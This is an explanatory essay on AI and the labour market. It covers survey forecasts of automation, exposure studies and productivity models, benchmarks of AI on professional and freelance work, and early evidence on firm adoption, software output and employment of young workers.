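The 2023 answers also contradict each other. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't expect machines to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis until 2050. Solving such a problem is one of those tasks, so the second date can't be later than the first. People asked about "every task" probably answer from a general impression of progress, without considering which task will take longest.

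## How do beliefs about human-level AI turn into forecasts for work?

In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds for every occupation by 2098. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and anyone using the survey to forecast the future of work has to decide which one to believe. Even a correct date describes only what machines can do, so a forecast for jobs also needs assumptions about how quickly employers will adopt AI and how much it will save them.

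### Tasks and occupations

The questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour are worded similarly. In the version that Sandkühler and colleagues print, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", which applies the same standard to whole jobs. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

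The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people (1,714 and 774 in 2023), so no respondent had to reconcile the conflicting answers. Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If both questions describe the same event, it must come from how people read them.

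The wording of a question can change forecasts substantially. In 2023, people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. But this 17-year difference is only a quarter of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The survey also asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only before the HLMI question. People who worried about wars or bans might therefore have given later dates for occupations, though this probably doesn't explain the whole gap of seven decades.

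The order of the questions may matter more. Before answering about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Suppose there are ten such occupations, each with an even chance of being automatable by 2047. If the chances were independent, the probability that all ten would be automatable by then would be about one in a thousand. They aren't independent, because one advance can make many jobs automatable, but the last occupation must still become automatable later than a typical one. The HLMI question calls for the same reasoning about the last task, but nothing prompts respondents to do it.

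The 2023 respondents' estimates of how far their own area had come toward human level also fit this explanation. At a constant pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for all occupations. People asked about "every task" may have been thinking of a typical task.

Respondents may also have read adoption into the question about occupations, despite the instruction. "Occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions in a way that "task" doesn't. Even Sarma and colleagues read the question this way in a report on AI forecasts.

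Nobody has settled how much each explanation contributes. If respondents were thinking about the hardest case, the later date is the more careful answer to both questions. But they answered a question AI Impacts didn't ask if they were thinking about adoption, though that question matters more for workers.

### Exposure studies

Another way to forecast is to estimate the share of each existing occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Economists call this share the occupation's exposure, which includes tasks that no one uses AI for.

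Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the best-known early study of jobs at risk of automation in 2013. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical program then extended the labels to 702 occupations, using nine traits, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, from a US government database. It classed 47% of American jobs as high risk. Frey and Osborne were vague about when these jobs could be automated, suggesting perhaps a decade or two.

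In 2023 the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2013. This refutes the many headlines that announced the end of half of all jobs, but not Frey and Osborne's study, which estimated what machines might be able to do rather than how many people would lose work. It is fairer to judge the study by its ranking of occupations. It gave mathematicians a 4.7% chance of automation and writers 3.8%, compared with 79% for heavy-truck drivers. That ranking looks doubtful in 2026, when AI proves famous theorems and driverless trucks serve only a few routes in Texas.

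The ranking still had some value. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, using a related measure, reported in 2021 that employment had grown by 6% in high-risk jobs between 2012 and 2019, compared with 18% in low-risk jobs. The headline number also depended on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks that individual workers reported, which vary a lot within an occupation, and found only 9% of jobs at high risk.

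Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, repeated the exercise for language models in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. About 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. Human raters judged that, with suitable software, models could speed up every task of a mathematician or a writer, so these occupations moved from nearly the bottom of the list to the top. Eloundou and colleagues gave no date, so it is hard to say whether they were right.

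The share of tasks counted as exposed to AI depends on the threshold for time saved. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) includes tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time, which make up 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks in the government database, or 62.6%. Saving six minutes an hour is useful, but few employers would eliminate a job because of it.

Anthropic has tried to narrow the concept to "observed exposure". A job scores higher if AI could do its tasks, if people often use Claude for them at work, and if a larger share of that use automates the task. Models could theoretically speed up a much broader range of tasks than people use them for. The measure captures little about workers who use a competitor's model, but it lets researchers track the gap between possible and actual use as it closes.

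Even perfect knowledge of exposure wouldn't reveal whether employment will rise or fall. Suppose AI halves the labour that a product needs, and its price halves too. With a constant elasticity of demand ε (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), buyers want 2^ε times as much, so the industry needs

2^(ε − 1)

times as many hours of work. If ε is 0.5, it needs 29% fewer hours. If ε is 1.5, it needs 41% more. American banks went through both phases. Cash machines let a branch run with fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them, so the number of tellers kept growing for decades. It fell later, when customers moved online.

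### From tasks to output

Economists use exposure to estimate how much AI will add to output. In the simplest task-based model,

gain ≈ share of tasks affected × saving in labour cost × labour's share of all costs

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. He started with an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI. A study of computer vision had suggested that automation would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of exposed tasks, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with language models suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour makes up 57% of total costs. The productivity gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over ten years. (The paper gives 0.66% or 0.71%, depending on the version.) Acemoglu then lowered his estimate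 to about 0.5%, because the experiments had mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn.

Acemoglu's critics mostly accept his formula but dispute his inputs. The table keeps labour's share at 57% and changes the other two.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Saving in labour cost | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Automation pays for every exposed task | 19.9% | 27% | 3.1% |
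| AI affects half of all tasks | 50% | 27% | 7.7% |
| AI affects half of all tasks and saves more | 50% | 64% | 18% |

The 64% in the last row comes from a more recent projection. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that in experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in leading models cut the time needed by 8%. The paper projects that this trend would make workers 175.1% more productive on exposed tasks. It assumes that automating all of these tasks is profitable, multiplies 19.9% by 175.1% and 57%, and gets a gain of about 20% over ten years.

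This seems too high for the stated assumptions. A worker who is 175.1% more productive needs 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64%, and no saving can exceed 100%. Putting 64% into the formula gives a cost reduction of about 7%, or nearly 8% more output for the same cost. That is still more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate, mostly because it drops his assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but it looks much less reasonable for language models that can switch from one office task to another without a new installation for each.

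All these calculations cover only AI that makes today's economy cheaper to run. They leave out new products and the possibility that faster research will raise growth for decades.

### Bottlenecks

The approximation breaks down when AI affects most of the work, because the tasks that don't speed up then take most of the time. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest stays as it was, the whole speeds up by a factor of

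1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes a team 40 hours, and AI makes 36 hours of that work instant. The other four hours of work remain, so the team can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. Making AI better at the tasks it already does can't raise output further. If AI makes those tasks ten times faster instead of instant, output rises only 5.3-fold. If AI can do only half the work, output at most doubles.

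This may explain part of the gap between Anthropic staff's belief that AI made them 12 times as productive and METR's finding that progress was only about twice as fast. If half the work went 12 times faster and the other half didn't change, the whole would go about 1.8 times faster. This assumes the staff were thinking of the tasks they had handed to AI, and METR doubted that their answers meant much anyway.

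The tenfold limit assumes that every project needs the slow part in the same proportion. Companies can sometimes redesign the work to avoid it, as online shops did with the sales counter, and customers can buy more of what has become cheap. But where the slow part can't be avoided, the people who can do it benefit, because their four hours now limit production and employers will compete to hire them. This advantage could end if AI learns to do that part too.

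### When machines can do all the work

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models an economy in which machines can do increasingly complex human tasks. In the model, automation lowers wages by pushing workers into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making each worker more productive. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it. Wages can fall even before that point if automation goes faster than investment.

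*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios and quotes one in which the economy grows by 18% a year after wages have collapsed. At that rate, it would be more than five times as large after a decade. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested growth of 30% a year or more by 2030. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, estimated that wide adoption of AI could add a total of 7% to global output over ten years, assuming that people would still do most of the work.

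Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, works out where wages settle. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth can't do without, from supplementary work, which it can. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though some supplementary work may remain for people. Output then becomes linear in computation and labour, which one can write as

Y = A × (C + hL)

Here C is the computation available, L is the number of workers, h is the computation needed to do one worker's job, and A is the output from a unit of computation. An extra worker adds A × h, so that is the wage. Nobody would pay more, because for that price they could buy the computation instead. Labour's share of income is

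hL / (C + hL)

If there is nine times as much computation as it would take to replace the whole workforce, workers get 10% of all income, and at 99 times they get 1%. In this example their wage is the same in both cases, because the economy has grown. A labour share near zero therefore doesn't by itself make workers poorer. They do become poorer if h, the computation needed to do one person's job, shrinks and nothing else changes to compensate. Better software could, for instance, cut h in half.

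These models are more informative about pay than about unemployment. Wages in them fall until everyone is worth hiring, but real people stop working when pay is too low to live on or less than they would get in benefits. The models also tend to treat human and machine services as interchangeable. A Dwarkesh Podcast discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell covers people who want a human barista even if a machine makes equally good coffee. Machines have no such preference, so money spent on these services would circulate among people. But people would also want what the machines produce, so part of their income would leave the human economy with each round of spending. The AI Impacts questions exclude such jobs, so some jobs could survive "full automation of labour".

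### Expectations inside and outside Anthropic

Anthropic compared what its staff and the American public expect from AI. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the country. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff from 9 to 12 August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

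Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, on average, and US workers expected 28%. These are shares of working hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Part of the gap comes from the kind of work people do. Americans in computing, engineering and science said 33%, and those among them who use AI regularly said 40%, which is still 35 points below Anthropic's staff.

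The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each thought that AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But staff expected faster improvement, with nine in ten predicting that AI would do such research on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, while at most 2% of staff did.

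Among both Anthropic staff and US workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Anthropic reports that the link was very similar in the two groups. Most staff expected a US unemployment rate above 12% in 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, while most US workers expected about 8% or less. The rate at the time was 4.2%. This suggests that much of the public disagreement about AI and jobs is about how capable AI will become.

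But the respondents could share a mistaken belief about economics, since few of them are economists. A pessimistic person may also expect both to lose tasks and to see others lose jobs, without having inferred one from the other. An older survey, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't show the same pattern. It found that most US adults thought AI would eliminate jobs over the next two decades, while experts' views were more mixed.

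The staff's answers imply economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, close to the 18% in the scenario where machines do everything and wages collapse. The public's answers imply 5.4%, and actual growth last year was 2.2%. Yet 95% of staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year. These answers are consistent because the company is growing fast and the two questions concern different years. If AI does three quarters of the work, each person can produce up to four times as much, so a company whose sales grow more than fourfold would still have to hire, but an insurer with a stable number of customers would not.

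Anthropic has an interest in these forecasts because its value depends on what people think AI will be able to do. Its employees may also overestimate a product they work on, but they try models before release and have larger budgets for using them. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, says Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. Other companies may not follow the same path, even with a delay, because few consist mainly of programmers and researchers.

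The work AI could do also differs from the work people will use it for. Portfolio reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. Both figures are far below the 28% that US workers think AI will be able to do by itself.

### The case for slow adaptation

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks this difference between ability and use is the most important thing to understand. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He compares AI with electricity. Someone first has to discover the principles, others have to turn them into products, and then companies and institutions have to change how they operate.

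The history of electric factories shows how long the last step can take. In the 1880s a factory typically used one steam engine to drive every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a single large electric motor gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, after factory owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

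An earlier essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could fail to notice when the Manhattan Project reached its goal, and the effects were immediate. The essay argues that AGI would have neither an unmistakable arrival nor immediate effects. Companies would need many additional inventions to make use of it, and these spread only as fast as people and institutions adopt them. It would therefore take years after a system's release to tell whether it was "transformative".

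Narayanan thinks AI is as important as the industrial revolution and that future jobs will be radically different. He also warns that someone who expects AI to replace all human work within a few years might try to get rich before it does. If AI instead mainly amplifies what people can do, that person will have missed the best years for building skills.

Narayanan's argument is convincing for hospitals, courts and power grids, where mistakes can do serious harm and rules are strict, but it is weaker for work that people already do entirely on a computer. Factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors, but an agent can use the same spreadsheet and email account as the employee it replaces. AI can also write much of the additional software that adoption requires. Narayanan acknowledges that programmers and AI researchers have been the first to adapt, and their work has changed within a couple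 of years rather than decades.

If established firms take 20 years to reorganise, a new firm built around AI from the start can undercut them. Its success depends less on how good one AI agent is than on how well many agents work together.

### Wages before jobs

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model this competition. Imas and Koh are economists at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. All three stress that their results are scenarios and not forecasts.

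Their example is an economy of 14 people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, six are writers with the reverse, and two are coordinators, who have a skill of 1 in both but help others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, so weak spots hold it back:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, when working alone. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

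Firms gain by dividing up the work, but people spend more time coordinating as the firm grows. The most productive size is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the members' average ability to coordinate. For the coders and writers c is 0.75, which gives a firm of six. Adding a coordinator to each team raises the best size to seven. As c approaches 1, the best size grows without limit.

Then AI becomes available, and anyone can run any number of copies at a cost of 1 each. At the stage that Imas and colleagues call minimal AGI, a copy is about as competent as the average person working alone and about as good at coordinating. Human teams are still far better, but AI firms enter the market and push the price of the product down to their own costs. Specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' pay from 2.41 to 1.30, but all 14 people still have jobs.

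So AI can lower wages without replacing anyone and without being as good as the teams it competes with. Before AI arrived, workers earned a premium because there were only 14 of them and buyers wanted more than they could make. Imas concludes that the effects of AI will probably show up in wages before employment. Radio Radio, an Italian broadcaster, reports that a stable employment rate is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't affecting the economy. The product also becomes cheaper in this example, so lower pay doesn't translate directly into a lower standard of living. Workers lose most if they spend their money on things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as housing.

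The order of events depends on how much people get if they don't work. In the first version of the example they get only 0.25, so wages can fall a long way before anyone leaves. Imas and colleagues also run a version in which they get 1. In that version, a mixed firm gradually replaces its specialists as AI's skills improve. If AI's coordination improves instead, specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once.

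Real labour markets may look more like this second version. Minimum wages and benefits limit how far pay can fall, and employers are more likely to stop hiring than to cut the wages of existing staff, which they rarely do. Jobs could therefore disappear before wages fall, especially for people just starting out.

Better coordination among AI agents could also lead to a single giant AI firm in a large market, but for now agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of language-model agents failed 41% to 87% of their tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information in handoffs or didn't check results. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents.

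The model and Narayanan's argument are easier to reconcile than they appear. Imas and colleagues calculate where an economy ends up once everyone has adjusted to a given level of AI, but they don't model how long the adjustment takes. Twelve specialists who lose their jobs "at once" in the model could lose them over 15 years in reality, and Narayanan's claim is about that period. The remaining disagreement is over whether new firms can adjust to AI much faster than old firms adjusted to electricity.

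### Economists' forecasts

Economists have usually been more sceptical than people who build AI that the technology will have large effects, but a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities found that economists were taking such effects more seriously. The study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. All three groups expected faster AI progress to reduce employment, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*.

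The economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, with AI that can run semi-autonomous laboratories and write high-quality novels. They gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, with AI that does years of research in days and shows as much initiative as a chief executive. With rapid progress, they expected 59.3% of American adults to have a job or be looking for one in 2030, down from 61.9%, a difference of about seven million people. Chivers (2026) adds that economic growth in the fastest scenarios could reach rates not seen since the Second World War (*Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*).

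The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published its own scenarios in September. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) reports the results, but the highest figure is 17.9%, somewhat below the headline's one in five.

| Scenario for 2030 | White-collar unemployment | Workers' share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Middle | 4.5% | 56.1% |
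| Extreme | 17.9% | 45.2% |

Workers currently receive about 60% of economic output. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows to $44.4 trillion and workers receive about $20 trillion of it. That is slightly more than they receive today, if both figures are in the same prices, but it would be very unevenly spread if nearly a fifth of office workers had no job.

The economists' 2.6-point fall is in labour force participation, while Anthropic's extreme scenario concerns unemployment, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A dismissed accountant looking for work raises the unemployment rate but still counts as part of the labour force, so participation could fall by under three points while unemployment rises by far more. The participation rate also covers the whole adult population, including nurses, builders and pensioners, and population ageing lowers it even without AI.

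Economists' conditional forecasts may be more useful than Imas suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that individual forecasts by economists like him are "not necessarily very useful". The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance before the mathematical results of the autumn, and some of them would presumably give a higher number now. A reader who also thinks rapid progress has become more likely can raise that number and still use the economists' estimate of how it would affect work.

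## What has AI done to jobs and output so far?

In November 2026 the best AI agent completed 41% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% a year earlier. US unemployment was only 4.2% in August. Both can be true because before someone loses a job that AI is able to do, employers have to start using the system, it has to raise their output or cut their costs, and they have to decide to hire fewer people. The evidence is clearest for what AI can do and gets weaker at each later step.

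### Can AI do the tasks people are paid for?

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (revised in July 2026), Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to tasks from their own line of work. The researchers collected examples of 6,648 tasks from a US government database, all of which a language model could plausibly speed up by at least 10%. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. The workers gave over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

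Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose steadily from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Longer tasks turned out to be only slightly harder. Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₁₀(t)

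where p is the chance of an acceptable answer, t is the time a person would need, and b says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They found a b of 0.27. If a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, this curve gives it 53% on ten-hour tasks. When they fitted METR's mostly software tasks in the same way, b was 1.08, which would give only 34%.

The steepness of the curve affects how much warning workers get. With a steep curve, a small improvement in AI can take it from almost always failing at a whole group of tasks to almost always succeeding within a year or so. With a flat one, AI gets a little better at almost everything at once, and workers have more time to see the change coming. Mertens and colleagues call the first pattern "crashing waves" and the second "rising tides", and they find mostly rising tides.

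A flat curve also makes time horizons misleading, because a small improvement in success greatly increases the length of task that models can do at a given success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's trend. With METR's steeper curve, the same improvement would have given a doubling time four times as long, about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

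If that pace continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, which they consider a fast scenario. The tasks were easier than real work in one respect, because each prompt contained all the information the model needed, whereas employees often have to search old files or ask a colleague for it. On the other hand, models could write at most 700 words and couldn't open or edit files, and the newest ones in the study are now over a year old.

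### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other tests compare finished work by AI and by professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average. Other experts judge whether the AI's work or a person's is better, or call it a tie.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on projects that freelancers had already sold on the online marketplace Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

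| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by professionals | 240, sold on Upwork |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, November 2026 | No score published for GPT-6 Astra | 41.3% |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The 70-point gap is due more to the kind of work than to the standard for success, which was similar in both tests (the 74% includes ties). GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models are good at. Most Remote Labor Index projects involve work that someone has to look at or listen to. To make a usable 3D model, for example, an agent has to operate design software and notice when two surfaces don't meet.

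Brand and Burnham also mention that the freelance projects take people much longer. This now looks like a minor factor, although it seemed a reasonable explanation in February. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that models did no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones. The models failed to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a trained musician, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

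The gap between the tests has since narrowed. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch report from Welingelichte Kringen, shows that as of 10 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, completing 41.3% of the projects, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The record in July was 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety says the best score has doubled every three months, but a score of 41.3% can double only once more because the maximum is 100%.

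Better test conditions account for some of the rise. Early agents had an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. But newer models probably account for most of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the organisers had extended the time limit and added software.

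A client would also have to check the work, which can be difficult. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. An AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. The savings can be small too. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of the projects cost the original client $200 or less, and the organisers allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project.

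The index leaves out physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and projects whose results take months to judge, so it can't show that AI could do 41% of all remote work. A high score on freelance projects also doesn't make a model a good employee, because a freelance brief explains nearly everything the freelancer needs to know, while much of what an employee needs to know isn't written down. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

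Recent progress on GDPval is harder to follow. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, although the company's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. OpenAI now uses an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without either model's score, we can't tell whether AI does most of these projects well or hardly any.

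### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The original question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. About 4% of firms said yes in autumn 2023 and about 10% two years later.

In late 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, so a bakery using a chatbot to write advertisements would now count. The share of businesses using AI jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording, then rose to 22% over the next eight months. Only those last four percentage points come from answers to the same question, so joining the two series would misleadingly show adoption more than doubling in a year.

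If adoption kept growing by four percentage points every eight months, half of American firms would be using AI in the spring of 2031. This is slow compared with the improvement in the models, and it fits Arvind Narayanan's view that institutions take years to adapt. But the figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher, because large firms are more likely to use it. A firm also counts as using AI whether one employee polishes an email with it or agents write most of the company's software.

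### Does AI raise output?

Software is the best place to look for an effect on output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. In several controlled experiments, programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but in METR's, AI slowed experienced programmers down.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the product. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

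It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this was necessarily due to AI, since the company changed in other ways over the same period. He and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (change among developers who started using AI) − (change among those whose AI use stayed the same)

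If everyone submits 10% more because a manager is counting, the increase cancels out in this comparison. In the preferred version of the comparison, AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the developers had reached by April 2026. A developer's output rose by only about 12% at first, and the rest of the gain came as developers used the tools more.

Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare each user only with colleagues who had not yet started, estimate average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time, which is plausible. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so the most eager programmers may have used AI the most because they were already getting faster.

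The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have inflated the gain by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, which could be chance). Many large companies depend on old code, so they may gain less than this firm did.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and people more often approved changes without commenting. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, so quality probably didn't collapse. But faults that make code hard to maintain may take years to show up.

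More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If writing code takes a little over a third of the work behind a release, writing it 2.8 times as fast would speed up the whole process by about 30%. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests a further limit, since people have only so much time to try new programs.

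Gains like these would be hard to see in national statistics. If AI raised output by 10% in industries that produce a twentieth of a country's output, total output would rise by 0.5%. Growth can vary by that much from year to year for other reasons.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence of an effect on employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who use records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of American workers. In August 2025 they reported that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. By their August 2026 update, the gap for young workers had grown to 19%, although they found no widespread displacement.

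The 19% gap compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in the others, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. If employment fell by 10% in exposed occupations and rose by 11% in the others, the gap would also be 19%. A gap of this size would hardly affect the national unemployment rate. If the exposed occupations would otherwise have employed 2.5 million young workers, the missing 19% would be 475,000 people. Even if all of them were unemployed, they would make up only about 0.3% of the American labour force.

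Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace the knowledge people get from books more easily than the knowledge they get from experience. New graduates have mostly book knowledge. The suggestion is consistent with the limits of current systems, which contain a great deal of knowledge but learn little on the job.

Their method compares young people in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the gap, but something that affects only certain occupations still could. For example, technology companies hired too many programmers in 2021, so they would probably have slowed their hiring of young programmers even without ChatGPT.

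Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler offer remote work as another explanation. Most jobs that AI can help with are done on a computer, so people can also do them from home. Beginners learn less when they can't watch experienced colleagues or ask them quick questions, so a company whose staff work remotely has less reason to hire beginners. The two explanations are hard to separate because similar jobs would suffer under either one.

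If remote work caused the gap, the gap should be absent in AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home. The Stanford group's original study found a similar pattern in those jobs, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. The timing also fits AI somewhat better, since remote work expanded in 2020 and the gap opened after late 2022. But companies may have taken a few years to notice that their new recruits weren't learning much. It seems most likely that AI explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

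For decades, Americans who had just finished college were less likely to be unemployed than the average worker, but this advantage had disappeared by about 2019, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. ChatGPT can't have caused this, because it was released three years later, though AI may since have made graduates' job prospects worse.

A Danish study found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programmers, journalists and teachers, and linked their answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT came out, they could rule out average effects larger than about 2% on either pay or hours. Their data end before agents became useful, and effects on people who were never hired would be harder to detect. Still, many of these workers were already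 using chatbots, so use alone doesn't quickly change pay or hours.

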